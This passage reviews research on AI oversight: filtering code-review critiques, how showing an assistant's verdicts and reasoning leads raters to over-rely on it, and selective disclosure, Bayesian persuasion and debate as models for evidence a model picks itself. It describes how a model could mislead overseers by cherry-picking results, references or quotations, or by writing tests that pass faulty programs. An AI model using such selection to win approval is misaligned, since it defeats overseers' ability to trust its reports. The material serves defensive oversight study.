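A developer can also generate a long list of critiques and filter it. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a filter that removes only comments that the changed code directly contradicts, so it keeps correct comments about other parts of the project. Its configurations had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Code found more faults, with a recall of 23–29%, but their precision was only 7–8%. At 8% precision, a reader checks about 12 comments for each real fault, compared with three or four at 30%.

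Lin and colleagues instead trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hold those back. The best model reached an F1 score of 76%, but predicting rejection every time would score 72% if the F1 score is for predicting rejections and the test comments had the study's overall rejection rate of 56.3%. A model trained this way also learns to flag correct comments that developers reject because they would rather not fix the problem. A team that uses such a filter to oversee AI-written code would need to test it on planted or known faults and count how many correct warnings it removes.

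## How much of an assistant's work to show

A model can give an overseer more than a critique. The fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues used for routing also assisted the people who judged the uncertain sentences, and it produced five kinds of material. In the paper's example, it checks whether strawberries contain vitamin C and provide a significant share of an adult's daily requirement.

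| Material | In the example | How it can inform | How it can lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Two queries, with web pages and a short snippet from each | The overseer has less searching to do | The choice of queries limits what the overseer finds |
| Evidence | Quotations: adults need 40 mg a day, and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg | The overseer sees the passages that matter | Passages that point the other way may be missing |
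| Reasoning | 58.8 mg exceeds the daily need, so strawberries are a good source | The overseer can check each step | A fluent argument can hide a gap |
| Verdict | Accurate | The overseer learns what a fairly reliable checker concluded | The overseer can copy it without checking |
| Confidence | High (95%) | The overseer knows when to be careful | A high score makes a wrong verdict more convincing |

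The lower rows leave less for the overseer to do. An overseer who sees only search results still has to read the pages and reach a conclusion, while one who sees a verdict can just accept it.

### Nine displays of the same work

Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unassisted, one saw only search results, and another saw search results with the selected evidence. Six saw some combination of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All the assisted groups read several warnings that the assistant could mislead them.

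The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least certain. Its own verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
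| Two opposed write-ups | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the split between right and wrong.

Only the display of evidence with search results clearly improved raters' overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the assistant was right and did not lower it when the assistant was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when the assistant was right, but they were correct less than half the time when it was wrong.

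Adding the confidence score to the full display changed little. Raters got 84% right when the assistant was right, and still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The score was never above 62% on these sentences, and an example in the paper labels 65% as "low". Raters therefore followed wrong verdicts even though the displayed score gave the assistant little better than an even chance of being right. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, the drop in accuracy could have been due to chance.

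The evidence display may have been harmless because it kept the useful part of the assistant's work and left out the conclusion.

The case for showing evidence is weaker than the case against showing reasoning with verdicts. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, there would be roughly a 19% chance that at least one would differ from the unassisted group as clearly as the evidence display did. The harm from wrong verdicts shown with reasoning was much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance. In a follow-up, 264 people who saw search results and evidence averaged 75.1% on the same 280 sentences, but some had taken part before, and there was no new unassisted group for comparison.

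Every assisted group spent longer on each sentence than the unassisted group, and the group with only search results took the longest.

Paying for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right. Unassisted raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the assistant got wrong, though their overall accuracy hardly changed. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those sentences. With the bonus, the evidence display's advantage over no assistance shrank to 3.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

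### When a verdict is worth showing

The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. If that share is *a*, then

rater's accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

With the rates in the table, showing the reasoning and verdicts gives better results than showing only evidence once *a* is above about 74%. Below that, the verdict misleads too many people. Once *a* is above about 76%, the assistant alone is more accurate than raters with either display. So a developer who wants the most accurate verdict should show people the assistant's verdict only when *a* is between about 74% and 76%.

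These limits would differ for other tasks, but the full set of 1,918 sentences fits the pattern. The assistant was right on 87.7% of them, and in a later wave of the experiment, assisted raters did better than unassisted raters but worse than the assistant.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found much the same across 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI system alone when the system was better than people, but it did better than either when people were better. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find the average loss when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023.

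People were better than the assistant on the 280 uncertain sentences so, based on the review, we would expect a benefit there, but only one display in nine clearly helped.

Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person, but a rater who mostly copies the assistant's verdicts is no check on it.

### What changes with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Each of the four groups had about 471 people. Unassisted raters got 82.7% of the full set right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier raters had scored with evidence.

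Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on those sentences. The full display with verdicts and a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%, but without the confidence score it had no statistically clear effect.

A likely explanation is that the evidence had made up for poor searching. A new rater might not know what to search for or which page to trust, so a few relevant quotations would help a lot. An experienced rater can find similar passages alone, but can still be misled by a wrong verdict. The bonus results support this explanation, since raters with more reason to try hard also gained less from the evidence. But people could join more than one group in the later wave, so some unassisted raters may have learned from seeing the assistant's work in another group.

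A developer who tests several displays once and keeps the best one may therefore be using a display that does nothing, or does harm, a few months later. The developer can detect this by continuing to give some raters no assistance and comparing their results with those of assisted raters. Detecting a drop like the one from 74.1% to 70.0% with 80% probability takes roughly 1,900 ratings in each group, even if all the ratings are independent. People in this wave completed 13 ratings an hour, so each group would need nearly 150 hours of work. Small teams may not have the resources to do this for every display, which is a reason to choose displays that do little damage when they stop helping.

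The assistant changes too. Jain and colleagues used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the other experiments described below also used models much less capable than current ones. A stronger assistant would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot, and raters who rarely saw a wrong verdict might stop looking for one. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

### Letting the overseer ask

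Unlike all of these displays, where the developer decides what the overseer sees, a conversation lets the overseer choose what to ask and in which order. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested such conversations in an early sandwiching experiment with an Anthropic chatbot that was often wrong.

People answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. Some came from MMLU, whose exam questions often require specialist knowledge. The others came from QuALITY and were about a story of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes allowed for each question. People could question the chatbot freely and reset the conversation whenever they suspected it was defending an earlier mistake.

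| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People using the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot's best result alone. But the study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person on each task who had done better alone than the chatbot did. They also told people the right answer after every question, which an overseer would not normally learn. This feedback probably mattered little, as accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

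The conversations also made people much more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than the rise in accuracy justified. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions and was right on 81% of those, so a developer who treated these answers as settled would have accepted 16 wrong ones.

### How much the conversation added

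Bowman and colleagues thought that careful questioning had helped. Participants said they asked for separate facts before asking the question itself, tested each option as a true-or-false question, or asked for a quotation they could look up in the story. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise taken the chatbot's.

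A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose people alone either know the answer or guess among four options. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those answers and take the chatbot's for the rest, and the chatbot is right on 57.2% of the rest, then

accuracy = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

That figure assumes no skill at questioning the chatbot, and it almost exactly matches the 75.4% that people reached with the chatbot. The calculation may overestimate accuracy, because the questions people can't answer are probably harder than average for the chatbot too. For the story questions, the same method gives about 72%, nearly five points below the actual result.

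The lengths of the conversations fit this account. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on the story questions, where people could check the chatbot's quotations against the text. The conversation probably did help them evaluate its answers there.

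Longer conversations don't prove that questioning failed, though, because people would naturally ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The stronger point in the reanalysis is that people can only contribute knowledge the model lacks, and they will have less of it as models learn more. When Recchia and colleagues chose specialised questions on which people did little better than guessing, people who talked to a model scored 71%, compared with 75% for the model alone.

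### Research after seeing the answer

Perhaps those people just needed a way to check. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a second study with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options, and the work on it went through these steps:

1. The participant states how probable each option is, without help.
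2. The participant reads an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 is right most of the time but not always, and updates the probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.
3. The participant researches the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gives final probabilities.

Half of the participants also saw research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One question was whether a Lojban word meant "cry" or "scream". Knowing this would tell them which of the two options was correct.

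The group without research questions got 74% right and the group with them 73%, so neither did better than someone who just copied GPT-4's answers. In the first of two recruitment waves, the research questions made people slightly but significantly less accurate. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help, and even the good ones gave people more to read. The drop in accuracy disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer, but that wave was also smaller.

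After looking online, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, including in the wave that paid for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one.

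This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't fully rule out that the available web pages would mislead anybody on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A clean test would have a second group research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and compare the two groups' confidence in the wrong option.

The researchers did recruit ten people who worked without GPT-4. These ten also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the two main groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, this may be luck. But seeing the same answers may also have made people's judgements more alike, as seeing the same critiques might.

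### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to hold back the assistant's answer until the overseer has given their own. Bowman and colleagues describe a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people and AI did worse together when the AI presented its answer and rationale first. Simple explanations also tended to make people trust the AI too much, which hurt the results. Some participants in the chatbot experiment found on their own that it helped to wait for the assistant's answer. One wrote that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

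Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that requiring people to make a first decision themselves can reduce over-reliance. This is called cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the advice. Accepting advice unread is often a reasonable way to save effort, but the requirement removes that option.

The freelancers in Recchia's study also had to give a first judgement, but they gave it before doing any research. On average, they assigned the correct option a probability of only about 53%, so they had hardly any opinion of their own to defend against GPT-4's. A first judgement is probably useful only if the rater does some work before giving it, and that takes time. In the first comparison of displays, raters completed about 14 uncertain sentences an hour. Checking each sentence properly and then reading the assistant's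 material could nearly double the time.

People who have committed to an answer may also reject good advice. Jain and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2025) found that a workflow with several transparent steps could reduce blind reliance on an AI system but might cause under-reliance. Whether to require that commitment depends on which error does more harm. A monitor deciding whether to let an agent delete files does more harm by copying a wrong approval than by ignoring a correct one.

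Collecting the person's judgement before showing the assistant's answer also gives the developer two separate verdicts. Suppose a person is right on 73% of two-option questions and the assistant on 75%, with independent errors. They will agree on about 62% of the questions, and be right on 89% of those. The developer can accept these answers and spend more effort on the other 38%, where the assistant is right only slightly more than half the time. If the person has already seen the assistant's answer, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Shared errors would also lower the 89%, so the developer still has to audit some of the agreements.

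Order also matters within a display, and it may have contributed to the over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment. The assistant's material appeared above the sentence raters had to judge, and in the example of the full display, the reasoning and verdicts come before the quotations. So raters could read the conclusion before they saw anything to check it against. Jain and colleagues didn't test the reverse order, so nobody knows how much of the harm came from the verdict itself and how much from its position.

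### Explanations, evidence and length

A more recent experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), varied the explanation people saw alongside a model's verdict. In it, 208 people reviewed eight claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Everyone saw the model's verdict and a certainty score, and could open two documents that the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. In place of an explanation, the third group saw the verdict and score restated as a sentence. People had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

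The explanations made no clear difference to how often people used the verdict. Across the groups, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning and verdicts together mislead people, because every group saw a verdict. No group worked without the model, so the study can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have reached on their own.

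The certainty score had a larger effect. People used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds of verdict were wrong equally often. Participants couldn't have known this, and relying more on high-certainty verdicts would have been sensible with a well-calibrated model. Before displaying a confidence score, a developer should check that it tracks accuracy on the cases people will see, including the hard ones.

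Explanations also led people to read less. Of the people without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some people probably treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence. That saves time if the summary is accurate, but if it isn't, they can miss the passage that would reveal the mistake.

Even so, people read more of the evidence than in earlier studies. Warren and colleagues report that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In a previous experiment with links to outside pages, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Placing the documents on the same screen probably helped, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and two documents are a manageable amount to read.

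The evidence on length is mostly indirect. In the fact-checking experiment, the two opposed write-ups contained twice as much text as the next-longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people stopped engaging with it. But they note that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so length may not have been the problem. People who saw only search results spent the most time and gained nothing measurable, while those who also saw a short list of quotations did better than unassisted raters. The difference between these two groups was too small to rule out chance. None of these experiments tested length properly, by showing the same facts and the same verdict in a short and a long version.

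Warren and colleagues had removed source names from the documents so that familiar sources would not sway participants, and many participants complained. Some tried to judge a source's reliability from its wording and format, and took statistics as a good sign. An assistant that selects quotations could therefore make a weak case look strong by choosing passages with statistics, even if every quotation is genuine.

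## What can be inferred from evidence that someone else selected

Quotations and test results can all be genuine and still mislead if a person or model picked them to support a particular verdict. How much an overseer should discount them depends on how they were picked.

Suppose an AI model claims that its change makes a program faster. It has run ten speed tests, which are noisy. Each test favours the new version with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The overseer sees three results, and all three support the claim. By Bayes' rule, seeing them multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

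likelihood ratio = P(what the overseer sees, if the claim is true) / P(what the overseer sees, if it is false)

| How the model picked the three results | Probability if true | Probability if false | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.343 | 0.064 | 5.4 | 84% |
| It shows three supporting results whenever it has them | 0.998 | 0.833 | 1.2 | 55% |
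| It shows every supporting result | 0.009 | 0.215 | 0.04 | 4% |

With random picks, each result contributes a factor of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and 1.75³ is about 5.4.

In the second row, the overseer sees three supporting results unless fewer than three of the ten support the claim. The chance of fewer than three is 0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸, or about 0.167, if the claim is false, and about 0.002 if it is true. The model can therefore usually produce three supporting results even if the claim is false, so the overseer learns very little from them.

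In the third row, the seven results the overseer doesn't see must all have gone against the claim. Each contributes a factor of 0.3/0.6, so the ratio is 1.75³ × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04.

Selection neglect means treating evidence that someone selected as if it were a random sample. Here it would leave the overseer 84% sure when they should be 55% sure, or even just 4%.

If the model shows three supporting results whenever it can, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how many tests it ran. Three successes out of three tests multiply the odds by 5.4. The factor falls to 2.6 if the model ran five tests and to 1.004 if it ran twenty. Running twenty tests often takes a model little more effort than running three, and the overseer sees the same three results in both cases.

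### What to conclude from silence

An overseer can also learn from what the model doesn't show. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom explained why a buyer should suspect that a product is poor when the seller knows its quality but doesn't disclose it.

Suppose a model has the results of ten tests run on a program, and every total of passes from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The model can show the true total or nothing, and it benefits when the overseer's estimate is high. If the overseer guesses 5, the average, when shown nothing, the model does better by showing any total of 6 or more. Only totals of 0 to 5 then stay hidden, so the overseer should lower the guess to 2.5. The model now does better by also showing totals of 3, 4 and 5, so the guess should fall to 1. This continues until only a total of 0 stays hidden. The overseer therefore learns the total in every case, even though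 the model is free to hide it.

The argument fails if the model can invent a total. It also fails if the overseer isn't sceptical and goes on guessing 5, because a model with four passes then has no reason to show them. And the overseer has to know that the model has a total to show. Suppose there is an even chance that it never ran the tests. A model with four passes or fewer can then hide among those that have nothing to report, and the overseer's best estimate after silence is

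(0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10/11) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 5/11) ≈ 4.1

Here 10/11 is the sum of the five hidden totals, each weighted by its chance of 1/11. A model with five passes still does better by showing them. So silence is much more informative when the developer can prove that the tests took place, for instance from a log the model can't edit.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people are sceptical enough of silence. They used a simple laboratory game in which a sender has private information and can disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders had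 good reason to hide bad news.

Overseers of AI systems seldom get feedback on the results a model left out. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a seller's silence means. For overseers, similar help could be as simple as an on-screen note that the model ran ten tests and is showing three.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

Seeing every result doesn't protect a judge if the other side designed the investigation. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both start with a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report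 the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why.

If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it incriminates 30 of each. When the judge sees an incriminating outcome, she correctly puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent.

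She reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70 cases.

A stricter standard of proof limits the damage. Her beliefs have to average out at 0.3 over all defendants, so if she convicts only when guilt has a probability of at least *t*, then

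conviction rate ≤ 0.3 / *t*

With *t* = 0.9, the prosecutor can get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, of which about three are wrongful.

A coding model that writes the tests for its own program is in much the same position as a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather. Suppose an overseer rightly expects only 30% of the model's programs to be correct, and the tests pass all of those but also three in seven of the faulty ones. Even if the model reports every result honestly, an overseer who approves the programs that pass will approve 60% of them all, twice as many as are correct.

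The prosecutor's advantage comes from the all-or-nothing verdict. If his reward were the judge's stated probability of guilt, no investigation design would help him, because that probability averages 0.3 under every design. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the persuading side when its payoff is convex in the judge's belief, meaning that it rises more and more steeply as she becomes surer of guilt. If the reward is the square of her probability, for example, the prosecutor averages 0.3 by revealing everything, 0.15 with the misleading investigation, and 0.09 by revealing nothing.

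This suggests that developers who reward a model for approval might do better to collect probabilities than pass-or-fail verdicts. But the calculation assumes a rational judge. If an overseer is gullible, a steeper reward also gives the model more incentive to make that person certain of something false.

### Checking one fact

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge can take the reported outcome as true, while an overseer often has to check claims and has time for only a few. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyse a listener in this position. A speaker makes a request whose merit depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, always wants the listener to accept, and can lie without penalty. The listener can check only one.

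In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a job applicant has had two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of the former bosses. Suppose performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the applicant deserves the new job if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the applicant says, her best rule is to check one job and hire him if the number is at least 1/2, which makes her wrong a quarter of the time. If she instead asks him to name a job in which he scored at least 2/3, and hires him if the check confirms it, her error rate falls to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule has a lower error rate. She sets the threshold above 1/2 because she knows he will pick his better job.

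In another example, a suspect's lawyer says that two witnesses have contradicted each other, and the judge has time to question only one of them. Letting the lawyer choose the witness doesn't help, because neither account alone reveals a contradiction. Under the best rule, the lawyer states what each witness said, and the judge questions one at random and releases the suspect if that witness's account matches the lawyer's report. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them, and the judge will catch this at least half the time. With ten equally likely versions of each account, this rule is wrong in 5% of cases, compared with 9% for the best rule without a random choice.

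When there are only two facts, the listener can always keep the error rate at or below a third by using one of two policies. If few requests have merit, the listener can reject them all. Otherwise, the listener can use a random check, which will catch at least half of the bad requests.

Long transcripts are harder. If one step in 200 is false, a single random check has a 0.5% chance of finding it. But developers have an option that Glazer and Rubinstein's listener lacks, which is to penalise a model during training when a check exposes a false claim. If a check exposes it with probability *c*, lying stops paying once

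penalty > gain from the lie × (1 − *c*) / *c*

With one random check among 20 claims, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain.

*Selected Facts* studies a speaker who chooses which facts to reveal, whereas in Glazer and Rubinstein's model the listener chooses what to check. In the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, the speaker doesn't always reveal the strongest fact. The listener therefore has to consider that the speaker may be understating the case.

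### Models that quote their sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe an early language model that collected its own evidence. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-based web browser. The model could search, follow links and save passages, and it then wrote an answer that cited them.

The references were meant to spare raters from researching every answer themselves. Nakano and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true, and that they agree with one another more often when judging support. The best version of WebGPT used best-of-n with 64 answers to each question. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser.

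Picking the best of 64 answers also means picking the most convincing of 64 sets of references. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists this as one reason AI systems might out-persuade people, and compares it to having a team of speechwriters and using the speech expected to work best.

Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. Asked whether people who dream of something and make a wish will succeed, WebGPT relied on a poor source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They also feared that citations would make answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely too much on those answers.

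*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) addresses the more basic problem of models making up quotations. Its model, GopherCite, writes a claim, the title of a document and then a quotation. As GopherCite writes the quotation, the software allows only text that exactly matches a passage in the document. Without this restriction, an early version copied quotations perfectly only about 75% of the time.

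Raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, 59.3% of the answers met both conditions, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative by the test's own standard. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

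More careful rating would catch that answer, but Menick and colleagues point out a deeper problem, which is that some true claims may be impossible to support with a quotation. There may be no web page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, and there is unlikely to be a short passage proving that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A model that has to support every answer with a quotation will therefore tend to make claims that someone has written down.

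The restriction on quotations also doesn't prevent selective quoting. A genuine quotation from a study can convince a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate its result. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, some of the most misleading arguments quoted real passages from the story. Still, selected quotations helped inexperienced raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, so overseers shouldn't do without them.

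### How persuasive current models are

Selection matters more when a model can produce many claims quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to change a member of the public's mind about a British policy issue. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

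On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them about 13 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the model did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

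Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. These correlations cover few conditions, and limiting length and speed changed other things about the conversations besides the number of claims. But people were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the other side had lied or made things up.

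Overseers should have some advantages over these participants. Nobody had asked the participants to look for errors, and policy questions have no agreed answers to check against. An overseer who has the sources on the same screen might well do better. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that helps little if an approval takes effect the same day.

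Limiting the number of claims a model can make would let the overseer check a larger share of them. Suppose one false claim decides the case and the overseer has time to check three claims at random. The overseer has a 25% chance of finding the false claim among 12, but an 8% chance among 37. The limit doesn't remove selection, because the model can still pick its 12 best claims.

### What an overseer can ask for

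Software can very easily check that quotations are real, and the disclosure argument depends on such a check. But the check would change nothing in the speed-test example, because all three results were genuine.

Disclosing the search helps much more. With the full record of ten tests, an overseer would typically see seven supporting results for a true claim, which multiply the odds by 6.3, and four for a false one, which multiply them by 0.15. Even knowing only the number of tests helps, because the overseer can then tell whether the evidence multiplies the odds by 5.4 or by 1.004. The record has to come from the software that ran the tests, because a model could leave some out of its own account. It also has to include discarded attempts, since a log of the searches behind WebGPT's winning answer would not include the 63 answers that lost.

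The overseer can also set the rule for selecting evidence before the tests take place. Suppose the model has to produce seven supporting results, rather than three, from ten tests. It can do this 65% of the time if the claim is true but only about 5.5% of the time if it is false, so succeeding multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 12. However, 35% of true claims will fall short. The employer's higher bar for a job that the applicant picks works the same way. Someone other than the model also has to choose the tests, or at least approve them, because setting the rule in advance is not enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor commits to his investigation in advance, and that doesn't help the judge.

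If the model has already picked its three results, the overseer can ask for one more at random from the other seven. On average, about 4.0 of those seven support the claim if it is true, and 1.5 if it is false. A supporting result therefore raises the overall factor from 1.2 to 3.3, and an opposing one lowers it to 0.65. One random result is more informative than the three chosen ones. Drawing at random requires a complete list, which exists for test runs or the steps of a transcript but not for the web. A second search with neutral wording is a partial substitute, but popular pages may all repeat the same mistake.

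Letting the overseer choose what to check is not always a reliable safeguard. In Glazer and Rubinstein's hiring example, the employer made fewer mistakes when the applicant pointed her to the evidence than when she picked it herself. People may also pick badly. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study researched GPT-4's answers however they liked and became more confident in the wrong ones as well as the right ones. A random check after the model has committed to specific claims avoids this because neither the model nor the overseer chooses what is checked.

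All these factors assume that overseers apply Bayes' rule, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that many people won't discount selected evidence enough unless they get feedback. Having the software do the calculation, or show a random sample by default, is probably safer than warning people that a model may have been selective.

### When a rival has the missing evidence

In 1986, Milgrom and Roberts studied when a decision-maker can rely on interested parties, and found that competition between them can take the place of scepticism. Even a judge who believes whatever she sees will decide correctly if, whenever she is about to make a mistake, some party prefers the right decision and has verifiable evidence that would lead her to it. In the speed-test example, a second model that gains from a rejection could show the seven results that went against the claim. The overseer would then have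 all ten results and would not need to guess how the first model chose its three.

This fails if the second model can't see the test results, or if the developer rewards both models for approval. It can also fail if presenting evidence takes effort or resources. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that in that case, under some conditions, each party discloses less when others disclose more, and adding another party can leave the decision-maker worse off. Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues nevertheless both suggest countering selective quotation with a debate in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim.

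## Showing the overseer opposing arguments

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, so each has a reason to reveal what the other left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models in this way:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
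4. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

After training, a developer can take the answers from the second step and skip the debate.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All possible points and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or hotel prices. If both debaters choose their best reply at every turn, the end of that path is evidence about which answer the whole tree supports.

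An example from mathematics shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. Bob asks how many of them are below 500,000. Whatever she answers, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. She then splits it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

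Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question. The assumption could fail if the judge already believes the lie or can't follow the refutation, or if the honest debater can't find the flaw.

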